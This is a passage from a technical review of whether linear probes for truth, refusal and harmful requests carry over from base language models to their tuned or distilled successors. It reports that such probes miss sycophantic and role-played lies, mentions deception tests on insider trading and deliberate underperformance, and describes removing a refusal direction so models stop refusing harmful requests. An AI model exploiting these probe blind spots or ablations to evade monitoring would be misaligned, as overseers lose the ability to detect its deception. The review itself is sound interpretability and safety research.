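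The version with only supervised fine-tuning gave similar results, with differences between −0.4 and +2.2 points. For Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its Instruct version, the differences ranged from −0.2 to +4.7 points.

Du and colleagues also tried a fine-tuned version of Mistral but dropped it because its performance on these datasets was no better than guessing. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare two probes, since a comparison is uninformative when both fail. But the successful results then describe only tuned models in which probes could still detect truth. The context suggests that "performance" refers to the probes. If so, a probe trained on the Mistral base model would not have worked on the fine-tuned version.

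### The jump from 81% to 96% on cities

On city statements, the probe trained on the base model performs much better on the instruct model than on the base model itself. The probe's weights are the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the activations. The instruct model's own probe reaches 94.7%, which also suggests that city statements are easier to classify in that model.

A probe could be more accurate on the tuned model than on the base model if tuning amplifies the part of the activation that represents truth. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for truth and one for something irrelevant, such as how famous the city is. A probe with the direction (1, 1) adds them and classifies positive totals as true. In the base model, true statements about famous and obscure cities have the activations (1, 2) and (1, −2), and false ones have (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The totals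 are 3, −1, 1 and −3, so the probe gets two of the four wrong. If tuning triples the truth number and leaves the other unchanged, the totals become 5, 1, −1 and −5, and the probe gets all four right.

Another possible explanation is that tuning shifted the scores so that more of them fall on the correct side of the threshold. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy would show which explanation is right.

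Instruction tuning doesn't consistently produce this gain. On the other five topics, the base probe's accuracy differed by less than four points between the base and instruct models, and in the Mistral pair the city score rose only from 93.8% to 95.8%.

### Steering the tuned model with the base direction

Du and colleagues report high cosine similarity between the truth directions of the base, fine-tuned and instruct models. This similarity helps but may not be necessary, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes that still work after the direction rotates.

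They also tested whether the tuned model responds to the base direction. The model received four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:". While it processed this prompt, Du and colleagues added the truth direction to its activations, or subtracted it, to reverse the answer. For false statements they measured the effect as

(P̃ − P) / (1 − P),

where P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before the change, and P̃ is the same quantity afterwards. If P is −0.8 and rises to 0.7, the effect is 1.5 / 1.8, or about 0.83. An effect of 1 would mean complete confidence in the wrong answer.

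In the Llama instruct model, the base direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on the topic, and the model's own direction had effects between 0.62 and 0.88. The two differed by at most 0.04 on any topic. The gap stayed about as small when each direction was used at its best strength from 1 to 10. In one example, the instruct model correctly labelled a statement that Paris is in China as false, but adding either direction made it give "TRUE" a probability of 94%.

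Unlike the accuracy figures, this shows that the tuned model's answers depend on the direction found in the base model. However, the direction may represent the word "TRUE" as the next output rather than the truth of the statement.

### Llama-2-13B

In an appendix, Du and colleagues repeat the experiments on Llama-2-13B and its chat version. They conclude that the results confirm their earlier findings, but that conclusion seems too strong. The figures are again accuracies in percent.

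| Test topic | Base probe on base model | Chat probe on chat model | Base probe on chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 95.4 | 99.5 | 99.1 | −0.4 |
| Spanish words | 96.9 | 96.3 | 90.7 | −5.7 |
| Inventors | 83.7 | 70.2 | 70.9 | +0.7 |
| Animals | 98.8 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Elements | 95.7 | 94.6 | 94.1 | −0.5 |
| Scientific facts | 71.1 | 79.0 | 62.8 | −16.2 |

On statements about inventors, the base probe drops from 84% to 71% when applied to the chat model. The chat model's own probe does no better, so the statements have become harder for both probes to classify.

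The result is different for scientific facts, where the chat model's own probe classifies 443 of the 561 statements correctly and the base probe, applied unchanged, only 352. The chat model therefore still holds the information, but the base probe misses much of it. This set is also the least templated of the six and the closest to ordinary prose, with sentences such as "Birds have feathers and wings" and the false claim that cacti store water in their ears.

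Oddly, the base direction steered the chat model on scientific facts slightly better than the chat model's own direction did, with an effect of 0.66 versus 0.63. The base direction may still work, but with scores that have shifted past the threshold, which would lower accuracy without weakening the steering. Du and colleagues don't test this. Steering may also need a less precise direction than classification does, because a large enough push along a partly correct direction can still reverse an answer.

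This single pair of models can't show that size caused the loss, because Llama-2 is also an older series than Llama-3.1 and its developers tuned it differently.

### What exactly the probe was reading

The paper gives two accounts of how Du and colleagues obtained the truth direction. In the main text, they take it from the last token of a prompt containing the four labelled examples, when the model is about to output "TRUE" or "FALSE". In the appendix on prompting, they write that they learned the direction from statements alone and used the prompt with examples only for steering.

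If the main text is right, the probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is about to give. Llama-3.1-8B presumably gets most of these easy statements right, so such a probe would look like an accurate truth probe. It would also have a good chance of working after instruction tuning, because the task in the prompt and the two possible answers stay the same. Testing the probe on statements that the model labels wrongly would help check this, since a truth probe should disagree with the model on them and an answer probe should repeat its mistakes.

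The appendix is probably correct, because it is the more specific of the two accounts. If it is, the model is not about to give an answer when the probe is applied to the statement, and the worry largely goes away. The steering results would also be more impressive, because a direction learned without the words "TRUE" and "FALSE" in the prompt would reverse answers that consist of those words.

If activations aren't centred, the zero point of a mass-mean probe's scores can be off, so the probe can rank statements well and still label nearly all of them true. Marks and Tegmark subtract the average activation before they apply the probe. Du and colleagues don't mention this step, and their formula multiplies the direction by the raw activation.

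Accuracies above 90% therefore suggest that some centring took place. What matters is whose average Du and colleagues subtracted:

- With the base model's average, the probe is frozen in the strict sense, and its success is stronger evidence.
- With the tuned model's average, the probe has had a small adjustment to its new model, although one that needs no labels.
- With a separate average for each test topic, a plain shift in the scores could hardly explain the 16-point loss in Llama-2-13B, and the direction itself would come under suspicion.

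The test statements are also easy. Each is a single sentence with an undisputed label, and the models read it instead of writing it. Du and colleagues describe chat templates only for their refusal experiments, so they seem to have tested the truth probes on chat models without a chat template. The results isolate the effect of the changed weights, but they don't cover conversations or sycophantic answers, in which a model goes along with a user's mistake.

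### Refusal behaves differently

A tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so almost any direction might carry over. Du and colleagues' work on refusal helps check this. They computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for 128 harmless requests from the mean for 128 harmful ones. Removing this direction from a model's activations should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

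The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused in tests with 100 requests of each kind. Du and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Requests and intervention | No intervention | Instruct direction | Fine-tuned model's direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

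The base direction has almost no effect, and its cosine similarity with the refusal directions of both tuned models is very low. The fine-tuned model's direction works much better, although a different group tuned that model on its own data. The two tuned models share a base and seem to have learned partly compatible ways of refusing.

A direction doesn't transfer between two models merely because they are closely related. Du and colleagues conclude that a model acquires its representation of truth mostly before post-training, while post-training changes how it represents refusal. This makes sense because learning to predict text rewards a model for keeping track of facts, but that text contains few examples of assistants refusing requests.

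The comparison between truth and refusal is less controlled than it appears in the table. For truth, Du and colleagues used the same layer and the same kind of prompt for all the Llama models. For refusal, they gave the tuned models official chat templates and the base model an improvised one, and they chose the best token for each model separately. The Llama base direction came from the fourth-to-last token and the instruct direction from the last. These choices may explain some of the disagreement between the refusal directions, but they can't explain all of it. In Gemma-2-9B, both directions came from the last token at the same layer, yet removing the base direction still left the refusal rate at 87%, while removing the tuned model's own direction brought it to zero.

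There are exceptions. In the Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat model, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction. Du and colleagues count this model among the failures, which is fair for adding the direction but not for removing it. When they added the Llama base direction to the fine-tuned version, it refused 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% when they added it to the base model.

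All the refusal results concern steering. A probe that only had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones might transfer well, since the base model can presumably recognise a harmful request even if it doesn't consistently refuse it. The refusal results are therefore best compared with the steering results for truth, where the base model's direction matched the tuned model's own.

### Probes that predict a number

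Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, also applied probes trained on base models to the chat versions of Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Yi-6B. Their probes predict the numbers a model gives for attributes of countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. They chose attributes that chat models often decline to estimate, such as the average IQ of a country's population or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation.

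The labels for these probes are the models' own answers, including answers that the chat models would normally withhold, so these are not factuality probes. Many of the attributes are ill-defined or can't be measured reliably, and Shrivastava and Holtzman don't claim that any of the numbers are right. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe for a model's associations still works after tuning, whether or not those associations are true.

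To obtain activations, they had the model read a neutral sentence of the form "This document describes [entity]" and recorded the last token at every layer. They then fitted a linear regression with the weights

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy.

Each row of A is the activation for one entity, y lists the numbers the model gave, and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ penalises large weights, so the probe is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

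Shrivastava and Holtzman trained their probe on the base model's activations and answers, applied it to the chat model's activations, and compared its predictions with the chat model's answers. They measured agreement with Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. For many attributes, the base probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model. Transfer worked best for countries, while some of the probes for political figures and invented names did much worse than those trained on the chat model. Shrivastava and Holtzman write that probes "sometimes transfer", which is more cautious than their heading for the experiment.

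In many of the failures, the chat model's own probe also did badly. The model has no stored facts about an invented name, so its answers may depend mostly on the wording of the prompt, which left the base probe little to find. In the remaining failures, the chat model may represent the attribute differently, give different numbers from the base model, or both. Comparing the two models' answers would help separate these possibilities. Du and colleagues avoid the problem because a statement about a city has the same label for every model.

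The successes also need some caution, because a probe could transfer without having learned any general direction. Shrivastava and Holtzman use the chat model's answers as the held-out data, so the same countries appear to occur in training and testing. There are only about two hundred countries, and each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe could come close to memorising a value for each country. It would then still recover Norway's value, for example, if tuning moved Norway's activation only a little. Du and colleagues' held-out topics make this kind of success much less likely.

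Adding ten to every prediction, or doubling every prediction, does not change a Pearson correlation. Like AUROC, these results would therefore not reveal the kind of shift that may have hurt the base probe in Llama-2-13B.

### From instruct to base, and to larger models

Du and colleagues write that truth probes can transfer either way between base and chat models, but they report accuracies only for probes trained on base models. The high cosine similarity between the two models' truth directions makes transfer from chat to base plausible. They also cite earlier work in which refusal directions from instruct models steered base models.

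Their causal tracing gives some reason for doubt. When they placed activations from a base model into a tuned one, the tuned model nearly always responded as it did to its own activations. Placing the tuned model's activations into the base model often failed to do the same, particularly for negated statements. They infer that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones that the base model can't use. A probe trained on an instruct model might rely partly on these additions and lose accuracy on the base model. But the probe might be unaffected, because it reads a single direction, while replacing an activation changes everything in it.

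Averaged across the six topics, the base model's probe scored 0.6 points higher than the tuned model's own probe in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 points lower in Llama-2-13B, where most of the drop came from scientific facts. Du and colleagues didn't have the resources to test models above 13B. They expect their findings to hold at 40 billion parameters and more, but these results give only mixed support for that.

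## Why can a frozen probe survive when the direction it reads has rotated?

Du and colleagues found high cosine similarity between the truth directions of base and tuned models, which readily explains why a frozen probe would keep working. Marios Tsatsos reports a more puzzling result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, where frozen probes ranked prompts about as well after further training had rotated the relevant direction by 17 to 35 degrees. These probes detect harmful requests, not false statements, so the results bear on factuality only by analogy. However, the geometry that explains them applies to any linear probe.

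### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos started from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each has an instruction-tuned version from its developer and a distilled reasoning version from DeepSeek. DeepSeek did the distillation by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1.

The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos averaged each prompt's activations over its last eight tokens and trained a logistic-regression probe on the base model. He then applied the probe to the successors at the same layer, keeping the base model's scaling of each activation value. Every test used a group of prompts held out from training. All the models read raw text without a chat template.

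He measured rotation separately, as the angle between the two models' mean-difference directions. Each direction runs from that model's average safe prompt to its average unsafe prompt. The table gives the angles and each probe's AUROC.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
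| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

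Moving a probe to a successor changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. The estimates are rough. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval includes losses of up to 0.045. Tsatsos also warns that his intervals are too narrow because the eight test rounds share most of their training prompts.

As the last column shows, the successor's own probe beats the transferred probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The successors had become easier to classify, which hides part of the loss from transferring a probe. The gap varied more on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. There the transferred probe scored about 0.06 below the successor's own probe on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, even though it scored higher on both than on their base models. On the instruction-tuned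 Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat the successor's own probe by about 0.03.

Tsatsos also checked whether training had rotated the safety direction more than other directions. He built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt is longer than the median. Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, and it rotated the prompt-length direction more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of about 30 degrees therefore seems ordinary for distillation.

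### What a turn of 30 degrees should cost

Thirty degrees sounds like a lot, but simple geometry predicts a small loss. Suppose a probe's scores for the two classes form bell curves of equal width, with their centres d′ widths apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose also that the classes form round clouds, with the same scatter in every direction. If the line between the cloud centres turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the distance between the centres along the probe shrinks by a factor of cos θ. The scatter stays the same, so the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation.

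The table applies this to a successor whose own probe has an AUROC of 0.93.

| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUROC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.93 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.92 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.90 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.89 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

A frozen probe can survive rotation largely because the cosine between the old and new directions falls slowly at small angles and AUROC is compressed near the top of its range. Even a 35-degree rotation therefore lowers AUROC by only 0.04.

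For the distilled models, the formula predicts that the base probe keeps between 0.82 and 0.86 of the separation available to the successor's own probe. The measured shares were higher, between 0.88 and 0.98. Tsatsos rightly calls this pattern exploratory, since it rests on four models, each with large uncertainty.

The instruction-tuned models don't show the same pattern, and the angle was a poor guide even to their small losses. Two of them kept more separation than the formula predicts and two kept less. In Qwen2.5-14B the direction turned by 17 degrees, which should have left about 95% of the separation, but the base probe kept 88%. In the distilled version of the same model, the direction turned by 31 degrees and the probe kept 92%.

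### Changes that leave the scores alone

A linear probe's score changes only when the activation moves along the direction of the probe's weights. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) define the "probe-invisible subspace" of a set of probes as all the directions in which activations can move without changing any of the probes' scores. For a single linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, this subspace has 4,095, so further training can change activations in many ways without affecting that probe's score.

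If a model's two class means differ by (2, 0), a probe with weights (1, 0) gives the classes average scores that are 2 apart. Suppose tuning then adds a difference in the second coordinate, so that the means differ by (2, 1.15). The mean-difference direction has turned by 30 degrees, but the probe's average scores are still 2 apart, so it works exactly as well as it did on the base model.

A new probe could use the second number too, and how much it would gain depends on the scatter. Suppose the two numbers vary independently within each class:

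- If both have a spread of 1, the best new probe has a separation of √(2² + 1.15²) = 2.31. The frozen probe keeps 2 / 2.31, or 87%, which is the cosine of 30 degrees.
- If the second number has a spread of 3, it adds much less. The best separation is √(2² + (1.15/3)²) = 2.04, and the frozen probe keeps 98%.

The angle between the mean differences is 30 degrees in both cases. As in the results for distilled models, the old probe does about as well as before and keeps more of its performance than the cosine predicts, while a new probe does slightly better. Tsatsos similarly suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions at right angles to the probe's weights, but he does not test this directly.

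### A cosine that takes the data into account

Two probes give nearly the same scores if their weights differ only in directions along which the data hardly vary. The cosine similarity between their weights can still be low, because it counts all directions equally.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which for two probe directions a and b is

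cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations around their overall mean, whereas the corrected mass-mean probe uses the covariance around the separate class means. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the Pearson correlation between the scores. It equals the plain cosine when the data vary equally in every direction.

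Take four statements whose activations vary widely in the first number and little in the second.

| Label | Activation | Score from probe (1, 1) | Score from probe (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | (5, 1) | 6 | 4 |
| true | (5, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| false | (−5, 1) | −4 | −6 |
| false | (−5, −1) | −6 | −4 |

The two probes are at right angles, with a plain cosine of (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 2 = 0, but both separate the classes perfectly. The two numbers are uncorrelated and have variances of 25 and 1, so Σ is a diagonal matrix with 25 and 1 on the diagonal. The weighted cosine is

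(25 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1)) / (25 + 1) = 24 / 26 ≈ 0.92.

The plain cosine can also be high when two probes score statements very differently. The probes (1, 5) and (−1, 5) have a plain cosine of 0.92 because both put most of their weight on the second number, but their weighted cosine is (−25 + 25) / 50 = 0. On the four statements above, the first probe has an AUROC of 0.88 and the second 0.13.

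As in this example, most of the variance in real activations lies in relatively few directions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents each token with 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 200 dimensions. They trained logistic-regression probes on this model's activations, using datasets that covered different kinds of truth and lying. They then tested each probe on the other datasets and compared its direction with that of a probe trained on the test dataset. A linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosine between the two directions explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

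One probe, trained on statements true or false by definition, such as how many sides a triangle has, had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary facts. Yet the plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including ones that transferred this well. Ying and colleagues argue that the same weakness of the plain cosine explains why Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between cosine similarity and transfer. That seems likely, but most of Azizian and colleagues' transfers failed, however similarity is measured.

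### Why the relation is almost a straight line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) later derived this relation in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. The argument needs only the separation between the classes along the old probe, which they call s and which is the same as d′ above.

1. Measure scores in units of their spread within a class, and put the overall mean at zero. True statements then centre on s/2 and false ones on −s/2.
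2. With equal numbers of each, the variance of all the scores together is 1 + s²/4.
3. If a probe trained on the test data separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are practically the labels, which one can write as ½ and −½. Their standard deviation is ½.
4. The covariance between the old probe's scores and these labels is (s/2) × ½ = s/4.
5. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a Mahalanobis cosine of s / √(4 + s²).

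The AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as before. Both quantities rise steeply at first and then level off, so they stay nearly proportional until the AUROC gets close to 1.

| Separation s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Near the middle, each increase of 0.1 in the cosine adds about 0.056 to the AUROC. Across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, some on topics other than truth, R² was at least 0.93, while for the plain cosine it fell as low as 0.06.

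The relation is weaker for mean-difference probes, which include the mass-mean probes of Marks and Tegmark and of Du and colleagues. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used this type, R² fell to 0.79. The relation also weakens when one class is much rarer than the other, or when even the best probe can't separate the classes well. Simplifying the calculation by keeping only the diagonal of Σ worked in the example because the two numbers were uncorrelated, but on the truth datasets it reduced R² from 0.98 to 0.44.

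### How far post-training moves activations

How much a model's activations change depends partly on the kind of training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the base models by reinforcement learning alone. For the same prompt, the activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and the base probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. The average cosines for the distilled models were between 0.79 and 0.96. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning checkpoints out of his main study because their activations had changed too little to test whether a frozen probe still works after such a change.

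Other work supports this. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares models that learned a new task equally well by either method. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means that inputs keep the same neighbours. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) breaks activations down into features and finds that supervised fine-tuning adds many new ones and suppresses many old ones, while reinforcement learning makes fewer and milder changes.

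Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured the distances between class means instead. They trained four instruction-tuned models further on mathematics or programming and tested seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking but not truth. Supervised fine-tuning moved the means closer together for several concepts, whereas reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers largely preserved the distances. This suggests that a frozen probe could get worse without any rotation, since classes overlap more if their means move closer together and their scatter stays the same.

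Reinforcement learning does not always seem to leave a model's activations in place. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The direction separating reasoning problems from factual questions had an average cosine of 0.45 between the two models, and 0.17 at the layer where it changed most. New probes still had an AUROC of 1.00 on both models, but the task was easy, since a classifier that counted words reached 0.99. Nabi did not apply the old probe to the new model, so we don't know whether a frozen probe would have survived.

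*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-32B using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score with a maximum of 1. CKA stays above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and drops to about 0.94 at the last. But CKA only compares how inputs relate to one another within each model. If training applied the same 90-degree rotation to every activation, those relations would not change and CKA would be exactly 1, even though a frozen probe could fall to chance. The neighbour-based score in *RL's Razor* has the same limitation. High scores on either measure suggest that a newly trained probe will work, but they are only weak evidence that a frozen one will.

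How much the activations change also depends on the text. *PRISM* (2026) studies mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, and finds that Llama-3.1's activations diverged most on web text, while Granite-3.3's diverged most on mathematics problems. A similarity score measured on one kind of text may therefore not hold for the statements a factuality probe classifies.

### Reading a cosine between base and instruct directions

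A high plain cosine between two probes, like those Du and colleagues report, is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that the probes rank statements similarly. The probes (1, 5) and (−1, 5) in the example point in nearly the same direction but can still rank statements very differently. A low cosine is even harder to interpret, because the probes may differ along directions in which the data hardly vary.

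The measured cosine also depends on choices that papers don't always report. Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring angles. Without that step, the cosine between the base and distilled versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it.

Even within a single model, two good directions can differ. In Nabi's base model, the mean-difference and logistic-regression directions both classified almost perfectly, yet their average cosine was 0.85. So a cosine of 0.8 between a base model and its successor would not indicate much change, while 0.45 probably would.

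The cosine between two directions, weighted or plain, doesn't reveal a shift in the scores. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming on the base models. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models, although the AUROC changed by no more than 0.042.

Ying and colleagues measured the R² of 0.98 for transfer between datasets within one model, not between a base model and its successor. Their derivation doesn't depend on where the old probe came from, so a similar relation should hold if Σ and the comparison probe both come from the successor. Neither paper tests this. Using the relation would also save little work, because training the comparison probe requires labelled data from the successor, and the same data can be used to measure the frozen probe's AUROC directly.

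The weighted cosine could still help diagnose a failure, such as the 16-point gap Du and colleagues found between the base probe and the chat model's own probe on scientific facts in Llama-2-13B. If the two probes' scores on those statements correlate strongly, the base probe's direction probably still works and the threshold has shifted. A weak correlation would mean the direction no longer fits.

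## What does instruction tuning change that a factuality probe can miss?

Du and colleagues compared base and chat models on plain statements, with no user involved. In everyday use, a chat model answers people who have opinions, give it instructions and sometimes ask it to play a role. Probes that classify plain statements almost perfectly can fail in these conversations, even when researchers train them on the chat model itself. It is harder to show that instruction tuning causes these failures, because most of the experiments use only tuned models.

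### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models on five kinds of statements: definitional (how many sides a triangle has), empirical (how many chromosomes humans have), logical ("99 < 100"), fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical (whether an action is wrong). They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds and removed ambiguous ones by hand. The 4,000 ethical statements came from an existing benchmark. For the first four kinds, the model receives a user's request for a fact, followed by the statement as the assistant's reply. The probe takes as input the reply's activations, averaged over its tokens.

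Two more datasets contain what Ying and colleagues count as lies. They built the first, on sycophancy, in three steps:

1. They asked the model a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again, adding a short biography of a supposed expert who favours a particular option.
3. If the model switched to the expert's option, they labelled the new answer a lie. They paired it with an honest case in which the same expert favours the model's original answer and the model keeps it.

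The model agrees with the user in both halves of a pair, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was more confident. The labels depend on the model's first answer, which may be wrong. But the probes did about equally badly when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Every switch on those questions produces a wrong answer, which a good factuality probe should detect.

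For the second dataset, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then added true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell. The user expects falsehoods, so the dataset labels the true statements as lies. With these labels, the AUROC would be near 0 for a probe that tracks whether a statement is true and near 1 for a probe that tracks whether the reply meets the user's expectations.

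On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four and to some earlier deception tests involving insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play. On the sycophancy and dishonest-persona datasets, however, their AUROC was only about 0.55. For sycophancy, that is little better than guessing. For the dishonest persona, it means the probes' scores did not consistently track either truth or the user's expectations. A probe trained on the dishonest persona had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

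A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions, which training on one dataset fails to find. The model clearly encodes the information that the joint probe detects, but "truth" may be the wrong name for it. To do well on every dataset, the probe must score true statements above false ones in ordinary replies and below them after the instruction to be dishonest, which a probe for truth alone could not do.

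They also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, using one general direction and directions specific to single datasets. Most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual information with information about sycophancy.

### The same recipe in base models

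To see what post-training had changed, Ying and colleagues repeated the sycophancy test on base models, using probes trained on every kind of truth except ethical truth. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the gap between the mean scores for honest and sycophantic answers falls from about 0.9 standard deviations in the base models to 0.4 in the 70B chat model and 0.3 in the 8B chat model. The factual and sycophancy probes also pointed in more similar directions in the base models than in the chat models.

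Each model had its own newly trained probe, so these results measure how well the training recipe transfers between models. The recipe produces less accurate probes on the chat models, but we can't infer from this how well a base model's probe, applied unchanged, would do on the chat model's sycophantic answers. It might do better than the chat model's own factual probe, as the base probe sometimes did in Du and colleagues' experiments.

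Ying and colleagues infer that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. This inference is hard to assess without knowing whose answers the base models read. The paper describes the sycophantic answers as the model's own, but doesn't say whether each base model produced its own answers or read its chat version's.

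If the base models read the chat models' answers, they were processing another model's text, and their probes may have done better simply by detecting wrong answers. The chat models' activations would also contain whatever led them to give in. If each base model wrote its own answers, it probably gave in on different questions, which may have been easier for a probe. Either setup could produce a gap in probe performance without any change in how the model represents truth.

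The gap may also partly reflect how strongly training penalises large probe weights, since the penalty affects which of many possible probes training finds. Ying and colleagues used a much stronger penalty for this comparison than for their main results on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models, the base models did better only with the stronger penalty. Even 0.74 is too low for a useful sycophancy detector.

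Two other studies fit the idea that sycophancy has a distinct place in tuned models. *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots activations at the answer token and finds more clearly separated clusters in Llama-2-7B-chat than in its base model. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* describes sycophancy as a conflict between truthfulness and compliance that instruction tuning builds into the same weights. It traces sycophancy largely to a single weight matrix in one MLP block in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Neither result shows how a factuality probe would behave, and a two-dimensional plot can misrepresent distances in the original activation space.

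### Asking the model for a verdict

The wording around a statement affects the probe even when the prompt contains no user opinion. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements inside a prompt that begins "Is the following correct?" and ends "Answer:". The statements were about cities, some of them negated or combined, and arithmetic with one to three operations. In harder factual tasks, the model judges claims such as "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany".

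Probes trained with and without the question had very different directions, which for simple facts were almost at right angles in some layers. Changing the wording of the question made little difference to a probe's direction. A probe trained on bare statements could lose much of its accuracy when applied without retraining to statements with the question. Accuracy fell sharply only at certain layers for simple and negated city facts, but the loss was large across layers for the counting tasks.

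Including the question improved transfer from arithmetic to facts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a probe trained on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52, the average AUROC on the three simpler factual tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.00. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, including the question mainly improved transfer from counting tasks to simple facts.

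Harder tasks remained difficult for the probes with every prompt. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The drop began at three cities, which suggests that counting caused it, since with two cities the model can check each fact separately without counting. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic stayed below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. With the prompt "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained on three-step arithmetic scored only 0.59 on held-out three-step examples.

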